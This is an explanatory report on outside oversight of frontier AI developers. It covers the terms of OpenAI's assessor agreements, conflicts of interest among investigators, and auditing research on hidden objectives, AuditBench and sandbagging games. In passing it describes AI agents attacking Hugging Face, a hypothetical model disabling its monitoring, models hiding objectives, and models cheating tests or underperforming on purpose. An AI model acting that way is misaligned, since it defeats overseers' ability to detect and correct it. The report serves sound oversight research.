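OpenAI's four assessors are examining different questions. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

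METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this arrangement was less than METR had proposed in October. thezvi notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on another review of monitoring.

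Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for this work is its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. Helping engineers fix a model is valuable, but it has little to do with independent oversight if the engineers decide what to do with the results.

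The table compares the two arrangements described above with the terms for Apollo and Transluce. METR's and Goodfire's new agreements are less specific. A dash means the sources named in this section do not give that term.

| Term | METR and Redwood's monitoring review at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR's 2026 assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessors? | — | — | OpenAI | — |
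| Payment | None to METR | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None, but Anthropic has given METR model access and tokens |
| Duration | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks | Eleven weeks |
| Devices | OpenAI's, kept on site | — | OpenAI's, on site | — |
| Models and data | Internal code and documentation | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Training data and measurements, results for unreleased models, forecasts |
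| Staff available | Some technical staff | Those OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI approves | Employees, through interviews and polls |
| What the developer may redact | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Any non-public information |
| May assessors disclose redactions? | Not independently | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Yes |
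| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI's contact, then executives and a board committee | — |

Transluce accepts no fee, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes one of the faults that the Gujarat trial corrected. OpenAI still chose all four organisations, and it can turn down individual members of Transluce's team. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those grounds are sensible, but a developer could probably use a confidentiality concern as a pretext to keep out a persistent researcher.

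One of Transluce's terms would have helped METR and Redwood in August. Transluce can ask for more access while it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Under this term, a developer that refuses a request for transcripts has to expect readers to find out. The term doesn't help with transcripts that Transluce doesn't know exist.

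The dispute procedure is weaker because it stays within OpenAI. Transluce can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report. The procedure, as Transluce describes it, has no outside arbitrator if the committee sides with the company.

### Redacting the evidence but not the conclusion

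Apollo's agreement contains the most explicit protection for adverse findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold data from Apollo when supplying it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because the data could hurt the company.

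The rule limits OpenAI's reasons for redacting, so its value depends on who can challenge those reasons. Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to switch off its monitoring in 14 of 2,000 runs, always after a particular change in training. OpenAI could not delete the finding just because it was embarrassing. But it could argue that the description of the training change was a trade secret, that the figure of 2,000 revealed how much testing it did, and that excerpts from the transcripts would help attackers. Apollo might then be able to say only that the model had "in some cases" tried to switch off its monitoring. OpenAI would have a plausible reason for each redaction, but readers could not judge how serious the finding was.

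The redactions at Anthropic had much the same effect, although nobody has shown that Anthropic acted in bad faith. Apollo's protection is its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. In the example, it could say that it had seen enough cases to be confident and that OpenAI had removed the number. Readers would learn a good deal from that if they trusted Apollo.

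The same rule is harder to enforce when it applies to access. An assessor can usually recognise a weak excuse for removing a sentence it wrote, but it cannot easily check a developer's claim that supplying a dataset the assessor has never seen is technically infeasible.

### When employees contradict the company

Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

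Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system raised an alarm about a model and nobody looked at the alarm for two days. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can publish the claim with the company's confirmation, which is better evidence than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to find the alarm in the logs or work out from other records when somebody responded. If it can't do either, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not that an employee described a neglected alarm.

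Employees' accounts are worth checking because employees misremember events and repeat rumours, and an engineer on one team may have misunderstood what another team did. A formal attestation also commits the company to a version of events that a court or a later investigator could test. But the rule works worst when employees contradict the company, which is when their evidence is most valuable. Richard Roll, the former Fujitsu engineer, said that staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Under a rule like Apollo's, an investigator would have had to ask the Post Office to confirm this, which it had denied for years, or prove it without Roll's evidence.

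A refusal to attest, like a refusal to release transcripts, can have an innocent explanation, such as the employee being wrong or nobody having time to check. Readers could draw a strong conclusion from a refusal only if OpenAI had a record of readily confirming damaging facts.

The procedure may discourage employees from speaking. Asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what somebody said, and may also reveal who said it if only a few approved employees knew about the alarm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. An employee who remembers the October dismissals would need considerable courage to contact Apollo under that rule.

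### Results on models that only OpenAI uses

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing any results related to such models.

Developers have a commercial reason for this restriction, because rivals can learn what is coming from the performance of an unreleased model. But about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model. Under Transluce's terms, METR and Redwood could have published findings about the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and almost nothing about the rest. OpenAI therefore accepted more disclosure after a real attack than it has in a planned assessment, perhaps because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

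The restriction could also make a true report misleading. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in released models but only 40% in a newer internal one. It could publish only the 90% figure. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, so a careful reader would know not to apply that figure to internal models, but could not know how much lower the internal figure was. The board committee would see both figures, which could be enough to get the tests fixed, but the public would be relying on OpenAI's own directors to insist on it.

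### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had already pledged to do. Many researchers consider the November agreements a retreat from that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the agents' messages on the German wiki, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow scopes. She said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. The Slack messages may contain the only record of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

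Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. According to thezvi, Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary when Altman had already committed the company, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but Balesni was describing something he had seen, and the published terms are consistent with his account.

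Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each of them different terms. It compared these terms with METR's October proposal, under which assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

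Developers also worry that assessors will carry secrets to their rivals. In August 2026, METR had access to confidential information from two direct competitors in the same week. Its staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August and made their last visit to OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation on 15 and 16 August. This overlap is a strong argument for vetting people and keeping laptops on site, but a much weaker one for excluding the company's handling of its own alarms, which would be of little use to a rival. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments addresses the central question of whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

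Transluce, which wants the arrangement to succeed, is the best source on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. It wrote that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI could still keep the promise later. Transluce expects a follow-up assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though the two sides have not settled the details.

### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

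Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership in mid-September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose embedded evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by large companies. The press releases about the partnership did not mention this possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions.

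Accenture may well assign different people to the two jobs, but a harsh report could still lose the firm business unrelated to evaluation. This gives Anthropic an influence over Accenture that OpenAI doesn't have over a nonprofit such as Transluce. Deep access is much less valuable if assessors have a commercial reason to be lenient.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was more revealing than anything Accenture is known to have produced, but it doesn't count towards the pledge on embedded evaluators. McCandlish said the work with METR began well before that pledge and was separate from it. The assessment does show that Anthropic can give an outside nonprofit eleven weeks of access to sensitive data when it wants to.

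### Checking the terms against AEF-1

The field has no agreed rules for embedding, as OpenAI says, but evaluators have written some minimum conditions for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to answer about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, have adopted it.

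AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Apollo's four months and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic exceed that, and so do Transluce's six weeks, even with the Christmas holidays. The monitoring review at OpenAI lasted 16 business days, and the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four.

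The standard also requires that the developer not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Transluce and METR appear to meet this condition, since they take no payment and do not belong to OpenAI. Goodfire's case is less clear. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence, but Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) observes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar even a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

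Bak-Coleman argues more broadly that the standard's questions about conflicts of interest are too narrow. For example, it asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did the year before or are discussing a job there. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, which is probably true of any disclosure form. METR disclosed in the Hugging Face report that it values good relations with developers, but disclosing this does not stop it from valuing them.

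AEF-1 mainly makes poor conditions visible, but it doesn't give evaluators more time. SecureBio could report that it had four days, a fifth of the recommended time, and publish its results anyway. This disclosure is still useful because it lets readers give SecureBio's reassurances less weight.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for much more in its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for access equal to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. It would limit redaction to a fixed period and to a few critical interests, such as security and privacy. It also calls for protection against retaliation and says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which would probably rule out Accenture.

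More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced terms with OpenAI that meet some of the letter's conditions. Transluce has editorial control, takes no fee and can speak directly to a board committee. But OpenAI can redact any kind of non-public information, and Transluce's access is well below the letter's minimum.

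Transluce may have judged that the public would learn more from six weeks of limited access than from a refusal, and it was open about what it had given up. Its decision also shows that an evaluator can insist on little when the developer can invite somebody else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed the letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

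## Where investigators come from and where they go next

Even if a law guaranteed investigators access, someone would still have to recruit them. Many of the people best able to interpret a frontier developer's records learned how by working for one, and developers also hire from the organisations that check them. Studies of patent examiners and credit analysts suggest that such moves can make overseers lenient, but banning everyone with industry ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

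### Careers in both directions

Both of the main government institutes have hired leaders from developers. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024. He had led a research team at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit that METR grew out of.

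METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Tom Cunningham, an economist on METR's technical staff, both used to work at OpenAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research before he launched AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier developers. Apollo and Redwood have depended less on developers for their leaders. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo after doctoral research in machine learning, and Buck Shlegeris came to Redwood from another research nonprofit.

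People also leave investigating organisations to join developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Fabien Roger went there from Redwood. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had come from organisations that test developers' models. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic and then at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni had worked at Apollo.

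Korbak's career shows that such a move can also help investigators. His job at OpenAI included dealing with METR, and someone who has worked for an outside tester is more likely to know what investigators need. If a rule had kept him out of OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt might have had a less useful contact there.

Investigators also move among the organisations that might check each other's work. Greenblatt was a Redwood employee on contract to METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR lists him among its technical staff. Cotra joined METR from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. If Redwood reviewed a METR report, its reviewers might well be judging the work of former colleagues.

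These examples can't show how common such moves are. METR's staff page lists 25 technical staff but not their previous jobs. To calculate what share of departing investigators join developers, a researcher would need a list of everyone who had left, including those who went to universities or unrelated companies. Those departures attract less attention than a move to OpenAI, so a collection of well-known cases would probably exaggerate the share.

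### What investigators earn

In 2025, UK AISI advertised research posts with total pay of up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000). The main American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Nonprofits can pay more. Transluce's advertisement for a *Governance & Policy Fellow* offers $200,000 to $300,000. METR's *Careers* page gives no figures but describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs".

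Developers pay employees in stock as well as salary. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards may have raised the average, and employees can't always sell their shares. Still, a technical investigator at the top of UK AISI's advertised pay scale would earn about an eighth of that average, which doesn't include OpenAI salaries.

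Governments can get around their pay limits by hiring nonprofits. Transluce's *AI Behavior Engineer* role includes work on the nonprofit's contracts with government evaluators, such as work on harmful manipulation for the EU. METR advises the European AI Office under contract. These contracts give officials access to people they couldn't afford to employ, but an agency that buys all its expertise may be unable to judge the quality of a contractor's report.

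### Shares, job hopes, friends and funders

UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often get their legitimacy from "independence and absence of conflicts of interest". Few people who know frontier AI well will have no conflicts, so each conflict needs a rule that reduces it.

A former employee who keeps shares in a developer loses money if a damning report lowers their value. Selling the shares ends this conflict. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. An investigator who owns shares in a rival has the opposite conflict, because they might profit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

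Hopes of a future job are harder to deal with than shares, which an investigator can sell. As an invented example, suppose an investigator owns $2 million of a developer's shares and hopes for a job there that would bring in an extra $4 million over four years. If an adverse finding would reduce the value of the shares by 1%, the investigator would lose $20,000. If it would also lower the chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, the expected loss from that would be $400,000. Selling the shares would remove less than a twentieth of the investigator's financial reason to be lenient. The shares would matter more for a former early employee who owned $50 million of them and had no wish to return. A policy that covers only shares can therefore miss the larger conflict.

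A contract with a former employer can also restrict an investigator. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed a secret agreement that barred her from disparaging the company. She recalled thinking it absurd that OpenAI could sue her for saying something true and reasonable. Later legal advice suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI released most former employees from such clauses in 2024. An organisation that hires a developer's former staff should ask the developer to release them in writing before they start work, because an investigator who is unsure what a clause forbids may stay silent about more than it covers.

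Friendships need a different approach, because divestment and a year's waiting period don't remove them. Organisations disagree about whether friendship is a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gives the example of an employee who investigates a grant to a friend or romantic partner. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, requires disclosure of romantic and financial relationships but not friendships in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, which avoids listing many of a reporter's acquaintances in every article. For an incident investigation, a sensible compromise would be to keep close friends of the employees whose decisions are under review from working on the findings about those decisions, and to have someone who knows neither side read the draft.

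A funder shared by an investigator and a developer can influence the investigator's whole organisation, including staff who own no shares and know nobody at the developer. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but its stated rule doesn't mention investors. It has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main source of money is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he has tried to influence METR's findings. He is also a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, so any pressure could favour alarming findings rather than ones that suit Anthropic. Limiting the share of income from any one donor would help protect against pressure in either direction, and publishing the amounts would let readers judge for themselves.

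### The rules in force

Evaluators disagree most about taking developers' money. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a market-rate fee because it wants evaluation to become a normal paid profession. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it accepts some developer money but limits it. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

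| Who the rule covers | Money from developers | Personal conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment, but free use of models | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that do not depend on the result, and no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Removes anyone with a financial interest in the company from that evaluation |
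| Transluce, in its pilot at OpenAI | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can screen staff for conflicts |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of yearly revenue | — |
| EU scientific panel | Members must be independent of AI providers | Members publish a declaration of interests |
| US federal employees | — | May not work on a case that affects their own finances or a company with which they are discussing a job |

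A dash means that the rules described here do not cover the point.

OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff is an odd way to prevent conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to object to an assessor who owns shares in Anthropic, but much less reason to object to one who hopes to join OpenAI, so Transluce or an outside body would have to check for the second kind of conflict.

The EU's scientific panel advises the European Commission on the most capable models, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The AI Act requires members to be independent of any provider of AI systems, a category far wider than the frontier developers. A strict reading could exclude an academic who advises a small medical software company. The Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

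American ethics law is strictest while people are in office. Breaking the rule on financial interests can be a crime, and new officials generally can't work on cases involving a company that employed them in the past year unless their agency authorises it. After leaving, officials can usually join a developer straight away, but they may never represent it before the government in a specific case they personally worked on. This ban does more to limit former officials' influence on the government than to stop current officials from trying to impress a future employer. British rules can even make departing officials wait before taking a job connected with their work.

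From January 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to MINT Research, these developers must commission independent third-party audits of their compliance and publish summaries. An auditor who owns no shares in a developer and has no friends or former colleagues there may still need its business the next year. If developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same arrangement that led to false reports in Gujarat.

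California has adopted a structure that could address this problem. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, the policy nonprofit that proposed such organisations, wants governments to license them because auditors who depend on developers for revenue may start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence could set conditions on owning shares in developers and taking jobs with them later. If California's registry also recorded auditors' past and later employers, researchers could finally calculate how often auditors move to developers.

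### The fear of secrets reaching rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have some reason to fear that embedded assessors will take secrets to rivals, although Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) gives no example of this. An investigator who has read one developer's training records would be a valuable recruit for another, even without having copied any files.

One measure under discussion was for the developer's employees to watch the assessors at work. This might stop someone photographing a screen, but it would discourage staff from speaking candidly to an investigator. Another was to bar assessors embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would have little downside if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026.

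METR has also tried to reassure developers by limiting which of its staff can see their confidential information. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information kept within small groups. But then fewer colleagues can check an investigator's conclusions, as happened with METR's earlier review at Anthropic.

Temporarily banning investigators from joining a rival would address developers' fear of losing secrets more directly than an escort does, and banning them from joining the developer itself would address the public's fear of leniency. Investigators could offer to accept both bans in return for wider access, which would give developers a reason to support a rule that also protects the public.

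### What each staffing remedy would cost

Cooling-off periods are expensive for the people they cover. Suppose an investigator earns $400,000 a year and a developer would pay $1.4 million, including equity. A one-year ban on joining any developer would cost that investigator $1 million, and the employer would have to pay an extra $333,000 a year over a three-year post to offset it. A ban on joining only the developer under investigation would cost less, but it might not achieve much, because the patent examiners were also lenient towards firms they might have joined and didn't. California law also voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a nonprofit there, such as Transluce in San Francisco, probably couldn't enforce a cooling-off clause against its own staff without new legislation. A cheaper rule would require investigators to report any job discussions with a developer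 and step aside from its case immediately, although it would not catch someone who waited until the report was out to start those discussions.

Divestment costs less because investigators keep the proceeds, but they may owe tax and give up future gains. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may both seek stock market listings, which would make sales easier. Federal employees who have to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but nonprofit employees can't. Transformer already bars its staff from owning AI funds or shares in the companies they cover. It would be strange to hold incident investigators to a looser standard than journalists. Recusal, which Apollo uses, is an alternative for large organisations, but a team of three can't easily investigate an incident without its best engineer.

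Higher pay would help government institutes most, since their salaries are the furthest behind. Raising the pay of 50 investigators by $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is tiny compared with what developers spend. Matching OpenAI's average stock award for the same 50 people would cost $75 million a year, slightly more than all the commitments METR announced in August 2026. Higher pay can narrow the gap and keep people who already prefer public work, but it can't remove the financial appeal of working for a developer. Raising salaries could also make a nonprofit more dependent on its largest donors.

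A secure ten-year post with a good pension reduces an investigator's need to please a future employer. But after ten years away from building models, investigators may no longer know what to ask for, and they may have made friends at the companies they visit. Rotating investigators among developers and giving them regular time for their own research would reduce both problems, provided their employer has enough staff to cover their absence.

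Universities and security firms have many capable people who have never worked for a frontier developer. A security specialist can trace how an agent got into a server but may have little experience of judging its motives from its chain of thought. A machine learning academic may have the opposite strengths. Both can have conflicts of interest, because developers fund academic research and hire security firms. They might also get worse terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control what they publish, whereas it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms. If other developers do the same, evaluators with fewer ties to developers will have less freedom to publish.

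Mixed teams could combine former employees' knowledge with outsiders' detachment. A former OpenAI engineer might explain how a training run works while colleagues from a university and a security firm decide what the report concludes. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing that a draft understates a finding, and they judge independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one notices. If all three learned the work at the same developer, they may share blind spots, and the chance could be closer to 40%. The outside colleagues would need enough authority to overrule the engineer, which is difficult when only the engineer fully understands the evidence.

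Investigators could also get current knowledge from secondees. A developer could lend an engineer to the investigation for a few weeks to explain log fields and locate files, with no part in choosing the evidence, analysing it or editing the report. The NTSB tries to limit manufacturers' engineers in a similar way. A secondment would cost little and give investigators knowledge that a former employee might no longer have. But the engineer could steer them away from an important file by answering only the questions they asked. Recording the questions and answers would let a second team check them later. The engineer would also need protection from the employer, since a secondee who points out a damaging file still has to go back to work there.

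### Would enough people be left?

The main objection to strict rules is that they would leave too few competent investigators. CNBC reports that METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that METR's role in auditing would depend partly on whether it could hire enough talent without neglecting its research. A team with no industry ties could also reach the wrong conclusion, or take so long to understand the logs that the developer's own report became the accepted account.

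Narrow conflict-of-interest rules would exclude far fewer people than broad ones. Suppose 100 people could competently lead an investigation, and 60 of them have worked for one of four frontier developers, 15 at each. Banning all former developer employees would leave 40 people, while banning people only from investigating their own former employer would leave 85 for any given case. Strict rules could also apply only to the people who decide the conclusions, while others with more ties to developers help interpret the evidence. The Oxford paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* similarly sorts candidates by whether they are both capable and suitable.

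The number of qualified people can also grow. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of AI models, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, according to CNBC. But it takes more than money to train experienced investigators, and until more people have trained, new evaluators will compete with METR and government institutes for the same staff. People could train by working on old incidents if developers released the transcripts.

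The shortage is therefore a good reason to be careful with long cooling-off periods and blanket bans on former employees. It is a much weaker reason to let investigators keep their shares or negotiate for jobs during a case, because most people could follow rules against both and still work as investigators. An Illinois law will make the shortage worse in 2028, when every large frontier developer it covers will need an auditor at once.

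## Tests of the logs, models and interpretability tools investigators use

A well-staffed team with no conflicts of interest could still reach the wrong conclusion about an incident if the logs had gaps or its software failed to flag the worst transcripts. Researchers have tested some of the available tools by hiding a problem in a model and asking somebody else to find it. Which tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the problem, and a real investigator wouldn't know that in advance.

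### Levels of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An investigator with black-box access can send text to the model and read its replies. White-box access adds the weights and all the intermediate numbers the model computes, and gray-box access lies between the two. The paper puts training data, source code, logs and company documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Wijk and colleagues had outside-the-box access to over a thousand transcripts, but they couldn't send any messages to the model that had produced most of them.

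In the payroll case, investigators with outside-the-box access might also learn that the developer had rewarded earlier versions of the model for using any password they found.

Developers have a good reason to guard white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the intermediate numbers this access exposes can help someone reverse engineer a model, perhaps recovering its weights. It suggests keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting evaluators query it remotely or work on site. That protects the weights, but the investigator has to trust the developer to run the right model and return the right numbers.

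### A blind search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing about fifty supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained their model to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams discovered the objective.

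One game with four teams can't establish which tools led to success, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the game with AI agents, which start each attempt with no memory of the last. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their results.

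Both tools require the developer's help. The training-data search also matters for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the secretive model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Black-box methods did badly against it. In one, the investigator asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the model completes a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. These two methods had revealed something about the secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, in the original game, but they almost always failed against the new version.

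The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a supposed flaw, whether it was recommending a film or urging someone to vote. Goodfire had published this autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model, so an investigator may not always need a tool built for the exact model under investigation. However, the researchers already knew the secret when they found the feature, which also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and they weren't sure it would have helped a team that was still searching.

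### AuditBench and its harder targets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

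| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Software that gives the model many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Software that gets the model to write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Software that forces many different openings onto the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

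The three best tools don't require access to the model's weights, so outside investigators may be able to use them. But commercial products don't always allow these techniques, so an investigator might still have to ask the developer to enable them. The techniques also needed good supporting software. When the agent had to come up with its own inputs, it did no better with them than with ordinary chat.

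Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a person or a stronger model might have followed the clue. The results are therefore better evidence of what this agent could do with interpretability tools than of what the tools can reveal.

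Allowing ten guesses was also generous, because an investigator who published ten possible explanations for an attack, one of them correct, would not have established its cause.

Investigators can also wrongly accuse an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities and others were honest. The investigators had 160 person-hours and then another 80, but they misjudged most of the models. They suspected honest models that the opposing team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. They did somewhat better once they could train the models themselves, but still misjudged most of them. The opposing team was trying to fool them, so the test may be harder than an investigation of behaviour that arose by accident.

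*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that nobody knows whether tools that help to find implanted behaviours, as in all these games, also help with behaviours that arise naturally. An incident investigator has one advantage over the players, who have to search for an unknown problem, because the investigator already knows what the agent did and can concentrate on the moments before that.

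### What a log has to contain

Ezell and colleagues list what a developer should keep so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The log should record the model's complete inputs, reasoning and outputs, each with a time and an identifier. It should also record what the surrounding software did, with the same details, because a filter or faulty code may have changed a message before it reached the model. To rerun the incident, investigators also need the exact model version and its settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the model's otherwise random choices.

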